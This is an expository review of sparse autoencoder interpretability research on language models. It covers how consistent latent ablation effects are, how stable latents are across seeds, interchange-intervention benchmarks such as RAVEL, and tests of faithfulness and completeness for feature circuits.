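Most ablation studies average a latent's effect over many prompts, which can hide effects that cancel out. If removing a latent raises a logit by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero, even though removing the latent changes the logit on every prompt. If researchers retrain an SAE and the new dictionary contains what looks like the same latent, removing it should change the model's output in the same way as removing the original.

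### Comparing one latent's effects across prompts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues tested whether a latent pushes the output in the same direction wherever it fires. They used Gemma-2-2B and three SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12, each with about 65,000 latents. The three were a ReLU SAE, which replaces negative values with zero, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, whose nested dictionaries of several sizes are trained at once.

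For each prompt on which a latent fires, they ran the later layers twice, once on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ and once on the reconstruction without the latent's contribution. The effect of removing the latent is the difference in logits:

Δ = logits(ĥ − z d) − logits(ĥ)

Both runs leave out the error term, so they differ only in the latent. Δ has one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The team scaled each Δ to length one, which gives a direction v, and averaged the cosine over all pairs of the n prompts:

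C = (sum of v_a · v_b over all ordered pairs a ≠ b) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose there are only two tokens, and removing a latent changes their logits by (−2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −3) on three prompts. The directions are (−1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). One pair has a cosine of 1 and the other two have a cosine of 0, so C is 1/3. A latent counted as having a single shared direction if its C was at least 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37° between effects. The team required at least eight prompts with a measurable effect and used at most 64.

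Removing a latent always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction, so every latent would score exactly 1 if the later layers were linear. A lower score means that the later layers respond differently to changes along that direction on different prompts.

### Latents for facts

Hoang and colleagues expected the most consistent effects from latents that carry a fixed piece of information. They selected latents that help determine which country the model names for a city. If a latent failed the test for a single direction, they looked for looser patterns, such as effects confined to a few dimensions.

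| Outcome | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected latents | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Insufficient evidence | 5,185 | 1,661 | 1,904 |
| Eligible latents | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Undefined pattern | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |
| Diffuse effects | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Effects mostly within a few dimensions | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Opposite directions on one line, or several distinct directions | 12 | 11 | 3 |
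| One shared direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |

At most 1.2% of eligible latents had one shared direction. The latents with insufficient evidence, 40 to 59% of those selected, had too few prompts with a measurable effect, so they could follow any pattern. The team did test the latents labeled "undefined", and they failed every test, including the one for a single direction. They belong in the denominator, but we can't say what pattern their effects follow.

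The test is strict because it compares changes across the whole vocabulary. Suppose removing a latent changes the logits of "France", "Spain" and "Japan" by (−1, 2, 0) on one prompt and by (−1, 0, 2) on another. It lowers "France" by the same amount both times, but the cosine between the two changes is only 0.2. Scaling every effect to length one also gives tiny effects as much weight as large ones, so noise could lower the score of a latent that has little effect. Hoang and colleagues did not compute the score for random directions or neurons, so low scores may be typical of any edit at layer 12 rather than a weakness of SAE latents.

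### Latents for copying and rule-following

The team also looked for latents that support an operation rather than a fact. In one task, a string of random words appears twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time. In another, the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, and the model has to find the triggers among distractors and give their label. A third task used made-up rules ("Every storpist is a stopin"), and the fourth used word translation. For each task, the team kept latents that were active at the final token on at least 90% of the prompts.

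This produced 239 latents across the three SAEs, counting each latent once per task in which it appeared. Only three had a single shared direction, and three more had effects within a few dimensions. Another 74 were diffuse, and 159 were undefined.

Yet removing such latents together can greatly reduce accuracy. Removing the nine latents mentioned earlier from the trigger-word task cut accuracy to 18.4%, although none of them had a single shared direction.

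For example, suppose a latent makes later layers copy whatever followed the current string the last time it appeared. Removing the latent lowers the logit of "apple" on a prompt where the right answer is "apple", and the logit of "car" where it is "car". The cosine between these two effects is zero, even though the latent does the same thing on both prompts. A better measure for such a latent is the change in the logit of the right answer on each prompt.

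Hoang and colleagues present this as an explanation that fits their results, but they did not trace how later layers use the latents. Four of the five TopK latents for copying were also among the nine for trigger words, which gives the explanation some support. However, a latent that fires on nearly any prompt would pass the selection rule for both tasks.

Few latents of either kind had effects along a single direction. Depending on the SAE, 14 to 36% of the eligible fact latents had effects within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the latents for operations. Part of this difference comes from the design of the tasks, because the team chose latents that stay active while the right answer changes. Adding a fixed direction for such a latent can't be expected to favour the right answer on every prompt, which may be one reason steering results vary.

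### Retraining with a different seed

All of this concerns latents in one trained dictionary. Retraining an SAE with a different seed, the number that determines its random starting weights, can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

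By this definition, two SAEs for the small model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents each, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Latents without a counterpart in the other SAE can still have accurate labels. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fires. Its similarity to its assigned partner was only 0.10.

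How much two dictionaries share depends heavily on their size and type. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents in SAEs with 512 latents, but only 54.5% in SAEs with 32,768. The larger SAEs also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once. *Position* (2025) reports that TopK SAEs with suitable design choices reach an average similarity of 0.80 on language models, and argues that researchers should measure consistency routinely.

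*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compared TopK and ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. In a TopK SAE, 9.8% of latents reappeared in at most 5% of other training runs. Only 0.3% of latents were this unstable in a ReLU SAE with a similar number of active latents, but that SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training reduced instability up to a point, but about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

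### Ablating a latent and its match

These studies compare directions, but latents with matching directions can have different effects. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire on the same input, even if both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly. Two latents can also fire on exactly the same inputs while their decoder directions are at right angles.

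Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects directly, but in the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP rather than in language models. These models turn a picture into vectors, one for each patch. In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from each SAE, and matched each latent to one in each of the other four SAEs, which gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

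Li ablated a latent and, separately, its match. If δ is the change in the model's output from ablating the original latent and δ′ is the change from ablating the match, the output error is:

ε = (sum of |δ′ − δ|²) / (sum of |δ|²)

The sums cover the same 500 images, which Li had not used for training. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two effects can be at most half the size of the original effect. For example, a match that has the original effect at half strength has an ε of exactly 0.25 and passes.

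| Setting | Matched pairs that pass, of 2,560 | Close matches that fail | Latents that pass in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 208 of 512 | 50 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 281 of 1,338 | 211 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many latents | 1,790 (70%) | 226 of 2,016 | 368 |

A match is "close" if its encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7. Only close matches passed, so similar directions were necessary in these settings. They were not sufficient, because about two in five close matches at layer 6 of DINOv2 failed.

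The controls make it unlikely that pairs passed by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random, frozen decoder directions. In two of the settings, Li also trained SAEs on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and only one pair passed. When Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed. The pass rates depend on the cutoff, and at layer 6 they ranged from 7.5% with a cutoff of 0.1 to 16.3% with 0.5.

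To see why a pair with matching directions can fail, suppose a latent fires equally strongly on 100 image patches. The second SAE has two latents with the same decoder direction, each covering 50 of those patches. Removing only one of them misses half of the original edit. Li calculates this mismatch at the edited layer as:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across patches, and r is the size of the match's activations relative to the original's. In the example, c is 1 and both r and ρ are about 0.71, so the error is 0.5 and the match is poor. A cutoff of 0.25 on this error mispredicted the full test's result for only 23 to 34 of the matched pairs in each setting.

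Such splitting explains few of the failures, however. Li allowed up to eight latents from the second SAE to jointly replace the original, which added at most five passes per setting. Even a weighted mixture of all the second SAE's latents raised the pass rates by only about two percentage points, so for most of the failures the second dictionary contained no good substitute.

Li's pass rates may not carry over to language models. The SAEs also used ReLU, which tends to be more stable than TopK, so TopK SAEs might have lower pass rates.

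### Disagreement caused by the measurement

Researchers can also mistake a difference in measurement for a difference between dictionaries. They often ablate a latent only at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token depends on the SAE. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, trained six SAEs on each of two Gemma models. All six started from the same weights but differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate, so latents with the same index meant roughly the same thing in each. For Gemma-2-2B, a latent fired most strongly at the same token in two SAEs only 13.9% of the time.

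Noël then estimated how much of the variation in ablation effects came from particular latents having different effects in different dictionaries. When Noël selected tokens separately for each SAE, the share was 7.6% in Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% in Gemma-3-1B. When every SAE was tested on the same tokens, it fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. Noël kept the seed fixed, so this does not contradict the results on seeds. But ablation effects from two dictionaries are comparable only if they are measured on the same tokens, as Li did with image patches.

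### Whether an unstable latent can be a unit of computation

Retraining an SAE doesn't change the language model, so if a latent appears with one seed but not another, and both SAEs reconstruct the activations equally well, SAE training at least partly determines the latent's boundaries. This seriously weakens the claim that the latent is one of the basic parts the model computes with. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

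An unstable latent may still affect the output, because ablating it changes a real activation. On average, though, unstable latents seem to matter less than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable and unstable latents from GPT-2's reconstructed activations. Removing unstable latents damaged next-token prediction much less, even when they removed four times as many to compensate for their firing less often.

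The model may also use the information in a group of unstable latents without dividing it up as any one SAE does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable latents lie in much the same low-dimensional region in every SAE, although the individual directions differ. They reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features outside the plane with nearly every seed, but the latents for the 20 within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Here, the plane is a better candidate for a unit the model uses than any latent within it. The experiment shows that features sharing a plane can produce unstable latents, but it doesn't show that this accounts for all the unstable latents in GPT-2.

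A latent that recurs with every seed isn't necessarily a unit the model uses. SAE training uses only the activations, so every run could find the same direction even if no later layer used it. An effect that varies across prompts is weaker evidence against a latent than a failure to recur, because a latent that triggers copying should change different logits on different prompts.

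## Swapping latents between prompts to change one fact

If a latent changes different logits on different prompts, a good test requires predicting the right change for each prompt in advance. One way to do this is to copy the activations of some latents from one prompt into another. If those latents carry one fact, the model's answer about that fact should change to match the first prompt, and its other answers should stay the same. This form of patching is often called an interchange intervention.

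### Moving Paris to Japan

Suppose a model completes "Paris is in the country of" with "France" and "People in Paris speak" with "French". A researcher suspects that certain latents at the token "Paris" carry the city's country. The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and record the suspected latents' activations at "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of", pause at the SAE's layer, and set the same latents at "Paris" to the recorded values. The other latents and the error term keep their own values.
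3. Run the remaining layers. The answer should now be "Japan".
4. Make the same edit while the model reads "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French".

Suppose one suspected latent stands for France, with an activation of 4 at "Paris" and 0 at "Tokyo", and another stands for Japan, with activations of 0 and 5. The edit is then:

h′ = h − 4 d_France + 5 d_Japan

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark from such swaps. It covers five kinds of subject, including 3,552 cities, and scores a set of latents (or any other part of the activation) in two ways. Cause is the share of prompts about the target fact on which the answer changes to the source's value. Iso, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about other facts on which the answer stays the same. The overall score is their average:

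Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

If a country swap works on 80% of prompts (Cause) and leaves other facts alone on 60% (Iso), the score is their average, 70%. An edit that does nothing has a Cause of about 0% and an Iso of about 100%, so it scores about 50%. Copying the whole activation also scores about 50% at best, because it changes every fact.

The prediction "Japan, but still French" assumes that the model stores a city's country and language separately and that the question determines which one it retrieves. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory of causal abstraction to make such hypotheses testable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with addition. The hypothesis is written as a small program whose variables include the digit carried from the ones column. For 17 + 25, the carried digit is 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, the carried digit is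 0. If we copy the 0 into the first calculation, the program returns 32. The researcher then copies the part of the language model's activation thought to hold the carried digit from the second prompt into the first, and checks whether the language model also answers 32. If the program and the language model agree on every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the language model. In practice, researchers report how often the two agree.

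### What a success or a failure shows

A successful swap is usually better evidence than successful steering, because it inserts only values that the latents take on real text. It shows that the chosen latents are jointly sufficient to set the fact at that layer and token, but not that they are necessary. It also doesn't completely rule out effect without use, because natural values can still act through a dormant pathway, as in the earlier three-number example. The swap may also create a combination of latents that never occurs on real text, such as Japan's country latent alongside Paris's other latents.

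A failed swap has more possible explanations. The latents may not carry the fact, or the error term may hold a second copy that the swap leaves in place. The model may already have moved the information to another token before the layer where the swap is made. It may also not store the fact separately from related facts. For example, if the model works out the language from the country, even a perfect swap of Paris's country from France to Japan will also change its answer about the language spoken in Paris to Japanese.

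To narrow down why a swap failed, researchers run a supervised method that uses labelled examples to find directions for the fact at the same layer and token. If this method succeeds where the latents fail, the fact can be changed at that layer and token without changing other facts, and the problem lies with the dictionary or the choice of latents.

### A yardstick for name completion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such a yardstick for the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. They described each prompt by three attributes: the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of each attribute, they computed one vector:

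u(right name = Mary) = average activation when the right name is Mary − average activation over all prompts

They did the same for the repeated name and the order. Any activation on the task is then approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors. To change the right name from Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's vector and added Anna's.

They applied this to the attention heads that earlier work had found important for the task, and compared the result with two kinds of SAE, one trained on the task's prompts and one on general web text.

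Makelov and colleagues first compared how well the dictionaries approximated the heads' activations. In one test they replaced the activations with reconstructions, and in another they removed the reconstructed part and kept the rest. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests. The task-trained SAEs were clearly worse, though not disastrously so, and the SAEs trained on web text were worse again.

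In the second test, which was about control, a search picked a limited number of latents to remove or add for each prompt, to bring the activation as close as possible to that of a prompt with a different name or order. An edit succeeded if the model then predicted the same token as it did with the whole activation copied from the other prompt. Exchanging one supervised vector for another succeeded more than 80% of the time. By changing up to six latents, the task-trained SAEs could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, and these edits often replaced almost everything the SAE had reconstructed. Results for the repeated name are less informative, because the model often predicted the expected token without any edit.

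The SAEs did better on interpretability. Both kinds had many latents that closely matched a description, such as a particular name in a particular position. In the task-trained SAEs, keeping only the well-described latents preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them did much of the damage that removing everything would have done. These interpretable latents therefore affected the answer, but the SAEs still gave poor control over individual attributes.

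Makelov and colleagues found two possible reasons. The first is that the SAEs had latents for many right names but few repeated names, even though one head uses both and ablating either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. This was apparently because the vectors for right names are slightly longer. When the team shrank those vectors, retrained SAEs had latents for more of the repeated names. The second is that the SAEs split the order of the names, which has only two values, across ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small group of prompts with nothing obvious in common.

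The study covers one task in one small model. The team did not tune its SAEs thoroughly, so better SAEs might narrow the gap.

### Facts about cities

Huang and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama-2-7B activations from Wikipedia sentences, but it did poorly on RAVEL. Of the several other methods they compared it with, the strongest was distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts with random directions, swaps the part of the activation that lies along them, and adjusts the directions until the swap produces the desired answers. A multi-task version also trains the directions to leave other facts unchanged.

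| Method | Score on new subjects | Score on new prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| SAE latents | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE scored slightly below the roughly 50% that an edit with no effect would get. But the comparison put the SAE at a disadvantage in two ways. Its swaps left out the error term, and this omission could damage the model's knowledge whichever latents were swapped. The team also selected latents with a probe, which is an unreliable guide to their effects, but selected neurons by how well swapping them worked.

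Even multi-task DAS could not separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, so the model probably represents these facts together. The Paris example is therefore one of the harder cases. Language and continent were easier to separate.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used the same method to select neurons and latents. They tried to change a city's country without changing its continent, or the reverse, using 40 cities for which GPT-2 small gave both correctly. To choose which neurons or latents to swap, they trained a mask, a set of on-off switches, so that the swap produced the right answers.

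At layers 1 and 5, DAS scored 94 to 96%, neurons scored 71 to 73%, and OpenAI's SAE scored 70 to 73%. Three other public SAEs scored 39 to 64%. After layer 7, DAS also did worse, because the model was moving the information away from the city's token.

Scores around 70% don't show much separation between the country and the continent. When the mask targeted the country at layer 1, it swapped 89% of the neurons. This changed the country 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. If both cities are on the same continent, even an edit that replaces everything preserves the continent. With OpenAI's SAE, the mask swapped about 70% of the active latents, and the figures were 95% and 51%. Both edits seem to have copied most of the model's information about the city.

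Poor reconstruction may also have contributed. When GPT-2 ran on OpenAI's reconstructions at layer 1 without any swap, it got 95% of the facts right. With one of the other SAEs, it got only about half right.

### Latents against neurons in larger models

Mueller and colleagues extended the comparison to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the public GemmaScope and LlamaScope SAEs. They again trained masks to choose neurons and latents. Besides facts about cities, they tested the carried digit and two kinds of multiple-choice question. For the multiple-choice questions, they hypothesized that the model first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter.

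The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted result at each method's best layer, with Gemma first and Llama second.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 85 / 83 | 71 / 80 | 72 / 72 | 62 / 62 |
| City's country | 67 / 64 | 65 / 59 | 56 / 57 | 57 / 53 |
| City's language | 70 / 70 | 58 / 64 | 59 / 57 | 56 / 57 |
| Answer position, colour questions | 93 / 91 | 84 / 73 | 65 / 65 | 77 / 68 |
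| Answer position, science questions | 88 / 84 | 80 / 82 | 70 / 67 | 74 / 72 |
| Carried digit | 35 / 65 | 43 / 58 | 44 / 55 | 35 / 45 |

Neurons scored higher than SAE latents in nine of the twelve comparisons and one point lower in the other three. For the city facts, half of the test prompts are about something the swap should not change, so doing nothing would score about 50%. The latents scored only slightly better on country, at 56% and 57%.

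On answer position, copying the selected latents did worse than copying the whole activation. The mask could have selected every latent, which would have copied everything except the error term, so the shortfall comes either from information in the error term or from a poor choice of mask. A poor choice is plausible for the colour questions because the team had only about 100 of them.

For the carried digit, every method performed at about chance in Gemma, including DAS, the supervised method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carried-digit variable, or may represent it in a way that linear directions can't capture. Since DAS failed too, this result is not evidence against SAEs in particular.

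### Whether supervised methods are a fair comparison

The comparison may be unfair to SAEs, because DAS is trained to make exactly the swaps that the benchmark scores, while an SAE is trained on activations without labels. Mueller and colleagues accept that DAS should score higher, and treat it as a reference point for what is possible. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary might divide up a task in a different but equally valid way, which a test like this could underrate. Unlike DAS, an SAE can also reveal concepts that nobody thought to label.

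This is a good reason not to expect SAEs to match DAS, but it doesn't explain why they fail to beat neurons. Nobody trained the individual neurons to represent these variables either, and the masks gave neurons and latents the same supervision. Makelov and colleagues' control test also didn't require latents to match human labels, because it allowed any small set of latents and a new set for every prompt. As Chaudhary and Geiger point out, DAS's success shows that separate directions for country and continent exist, and an SAE whose latents covered those directions could have done equally well.

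However, DAS searches for whatever direction changes the answer, so it might find one that works through a dormant pathway. Its high scores are strong evidence of control but weaker evidence of how the unedited model works, so some of its lead over SAEs may not reflect a better description of the model. DAS is also not the upper limit, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team improved on the benchmark's earlier results with low-dimensional and non-linear projections.

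A newer method also outperforms SAEs on the same benchmark. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides the activation space into regions and describes each activation by the centre of its region plus an offset along a few directions specific to that region. Like an SAE, the method learns from activations without labels, and a trained mask then selects the parts to swap. It beat SAE latents by 4 to 14 points on the city facts and slightly beat DAS on continents (85.7% against 84.2% in Gemma). On the colour questions in Gemma, it scored 80%, compared with 65% for SAE latents and 92% for DAS.

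This suggests that the SAEs have other problems besides a lack of labels. But Shafran and colleagues trained their method on the benchmark's training prompts, while the public SAEs were trained on general text. Makelov and colleagues' SAEs also did better when trained on the task, so the training data may account for some of the gain.

### Recent scores and what they respond to

RAVEL is now part of SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran RAVEL five times on one GemmaScope SAE with different random seeds. The Disentangle score averaged 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Cause averaged 0.676, which implies an Iso of about 0.74. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports similar figures for newly trained SAEs on the same model, with a Cause of 0.698 and an Iso of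 0.736.

The overall score is therefore very repeatable, and Chanin found it was one of the few SAEBench measures that could reliably distinguish closely related SAEs. The Cause score alone is much noisier. Cause scores from two single runs have to differ by about 0.075 for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 for the overall score.

It is less clear that a higher RAVEL score means a better dictionary. Chanin could check some other measures against artificial data with known features, but could not check RAVEL this way because it needs a real language model to intervene on. The score also hardly changes after modifications that ought to matter. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one type of SAE scored 0.657 after training on a small random sample and 0.641 after training on 100 times as much data. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that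 reduces feature absorption but leaves the RAVEL score about the same. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some parts frozen at random values scored about as well as fully trained ones. A successful swap can therefore be good evidence of what the swapped latents do without being evidence that SAE training discovered them.

### Steering one concept and disturbing others

RAVEL checks for side effects only among facts about the same subject. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for side effects among four unrelated properties of a sentence: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and topic. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's properties exactly, and trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

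Judging by when the latents fired, the concepts looked well separated. Most latents tracked only one concept, although each concept was spread over at least ten latents. The team then chose one latent for each value of a concept, such as "past tense", using a gradient estimate of its effect. They set it to five times its maximum activation, kept the error term, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how every concept changed. They defined selectivity as:

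selectivity = size of the effect on the intended concept / total size of the effects on unrelated concepts

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, SAE type and training data, and 0.62 in the other. A selectivity of 0.25 means the unwanted effects add up to four times the intended one. They are spread over seven to nine unrelated values, so each is about half the size of the intended effect on average. A few latents were much more selective, and the best scored 2.74.

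The unwanted effects were at least predictable. When the team steered with two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Yet each latent still changed several concepts, so additive effects don't show that two latents control separate concepts.

These results probably exaggerate the side effects of ordinary swaps. Five times the maximum activation is far outside the natural range, and gradient estimates are unreliable there. The team also steered only one latent per concept, even though each concept was spread over many. In Chanin's tests, which used natural values, swaps left other facts unchanged about three-quarters of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because RAVEL counts only changed answers, while the probes also detect shifts too small to change an answer. Mueller and colleagues recommend a supervised method for any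 concept that researchers can name in advance, because their probes identified the four concepts much more accurately than any SAE latent did.

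## Testing circuits made of latents

The tests described so far edit latents and measure the change in the output, without tracing the steps that produce it. Liu and colleagues, for example, ablated more than a thousand narrative latents together and limited their causal claims to the set as a whole. A latent that detects a plural noun might raise the logit of "are" directly, or it might activate latents in later layers that do so. A circuit is a hypothesis about these steps. It consists of a small set of latents, usually from several layers, and the connections through which they affect each other and the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests of such connections among the stronger kinds of evidence that a latent has a role in the model's computation.

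### Building a circuit

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from the latents of Pythia-70M and later Gemma-2-2B. Each transformer layer has attention heads and an MLP block, which contains the layer's neurons and processes each token separately. The team used separate SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream so that they could use a circuit to trace information through all three.

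Their main test case was subject-verb agreement. They paired prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured m, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They then built the circuit in three steps:

1. Score every latent at every token position by estimating how much m would change if the latent took its value from the other prompt. Average the scores over many pairs.
2. Keep the latents whose average score, ignoring its sign, exceeds a threshold.
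3. Estimate in a similar way how much of each latent's effect passes through each later latent, and keep the connections that exceed a second threshold.

The scores come from gradients. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so the team used integrated gradients with ten steps.

Error terms go through the same procedure. Each SAE's error term at each token counts as one node of the circuit, alongside the latents. Nobody can label an error node, but including it shows where the behaviour depends on something the SAEs missed.

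### Faithfulness and completeness

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues mean-ablated every node outside it and measured how much of the model's performance remained:

faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average of m for the full model M, m(C) is the average with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) is the average with every node ablated. If these are 5, 4 and 1, faithfulness is (4 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 3/4, compared with 1 for a perfect circuit.

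Completeness reverses the test. It ablates the circuit and keeps the rest of the model, written M∖C:

completeness score = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The ideal completeness score is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can do the task. This score can detect a backup that the faithfulness score misses. In the earlier example, where either of two latents is enough for the right answer, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness score is also 1 because the rest of the model contains the other latent.

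Marks and colleagues averaged over the task's own prompts, which leaves in place any latent that is constant across them. Both scores therefore measure only how the model distinguishes between prompts within the task, not everything the task requires.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

The team tested four sentence types on prompts it had not used to find the circuits. It ignored the first third of each circuit, because early latents mostly respond to particular words and the test prompts contained different ones.

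In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues needed about 500 nodes, compared with about 50,000 neurons. These figures overstate the latents' advantage over neurons, because some of the nodes are error terms, and each error term is a whole vector rather than a single number. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged performance, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage.

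The completeness results are less open to this objection. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even when the team left every error term in place. Doing the same damage by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B. This is good evidence that the model needs those latents for the task, although the team compared them with neurons and not with other latents of similar strength.

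The team also examined smaller circuits by hand. In "The girl that the teacher sees", the next verb has to agree with "girl", although "teacher" is closer. Both models seemed to handle this in two ways. Some latents detected whether the main subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs throughout. Others detected the end of the clause about the teacher and carried information about the subject's number to that point. Gemma-2-2B also had latents that stayed active through a whole noun phrase and tracked its number.

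This is a detailed account of how latents work together, but it covers only part of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues set the threshold high enough to leave a manageable number of nodes (86 in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma-2-2B), and both circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Larger circuits accounted for most of the performance, but the team did not interpret them in the same detail.

A different search method may produce circuits that are both small and faithful. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trains a mask that switches latents on or off, using SAEs at only some points in the residual stream. One of its circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents. But like the trained swaps in the previous section, this search may find latents that the unedited model doesn't rely on.

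### Whether a circuit belongs to its task

A circuit can pass these tests and still be a poor description of the task. It may average over examples that the model solves with different latents, or consist of latents that the model needs for almost any task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tests for both problems, mostly with attention heads, MLP blocks and neurons in five models. It repeats the study with GemmaScope latents in Gemma-2-2B on six tasks.

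They first built a separate circuit C_i for each of 1,000 examples per task, from the top 10% of latents that received a score. The task's circuit S then consisted of the latents that appeared in at least half of these. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Reuse averaged 17.3% for latents. It was 41% for two-digit addition, but only 2 to 5% for logic problems and for two sets of science questions. When the team built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead, reuse was 91 to 100% on every task. Dictionary size doesn't seem to explain the low figure for latents, because SAEs with four times as many latents gave similar results on the three tasks the team checked.

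Next, they zero-ablated the task's circuit and compared the damage with that from a control set of the same size, drawn at random from latents outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy with control ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / original accuracy

Necessity was between 0.57 and 0.75 for addition, the science questions and a multiple-choice task about colours. It was close to zero for logic, where the model already performed at chance, and for name completion.

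The control is weaker than it looks because many control latents may have been inactive on most test prompts. A latent in the circuit must score highly on at least half of the examples, while a control latent needs a score on only one.

Name completion is the most informative case. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents in the task's circuit, and accuracy stayed at 100%. But when they ablated each example's own top latents instead, the right name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ from example to example. This fits Munigety's finding of separate latents for separate names in GPT-2 small. However, the second ablation removed between 1,000 and 3,000 latents per example, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop.

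To test specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and measured accuracy on all six tasks. With their own circuits ablated, addition lost all of its accuracy, and the colour and science tasks lost 55 to 72% of theirs. With another task's circuit ablated, these four tasks lost 26 to 31% on average. Across all six tasks, the loss from ablating a task's own circuit exceeded the loss from ablating another task's by an average of 28.3% of the original accuracy. This gap was about the same for neurons, but there was no gap for heads and MLP blocks.

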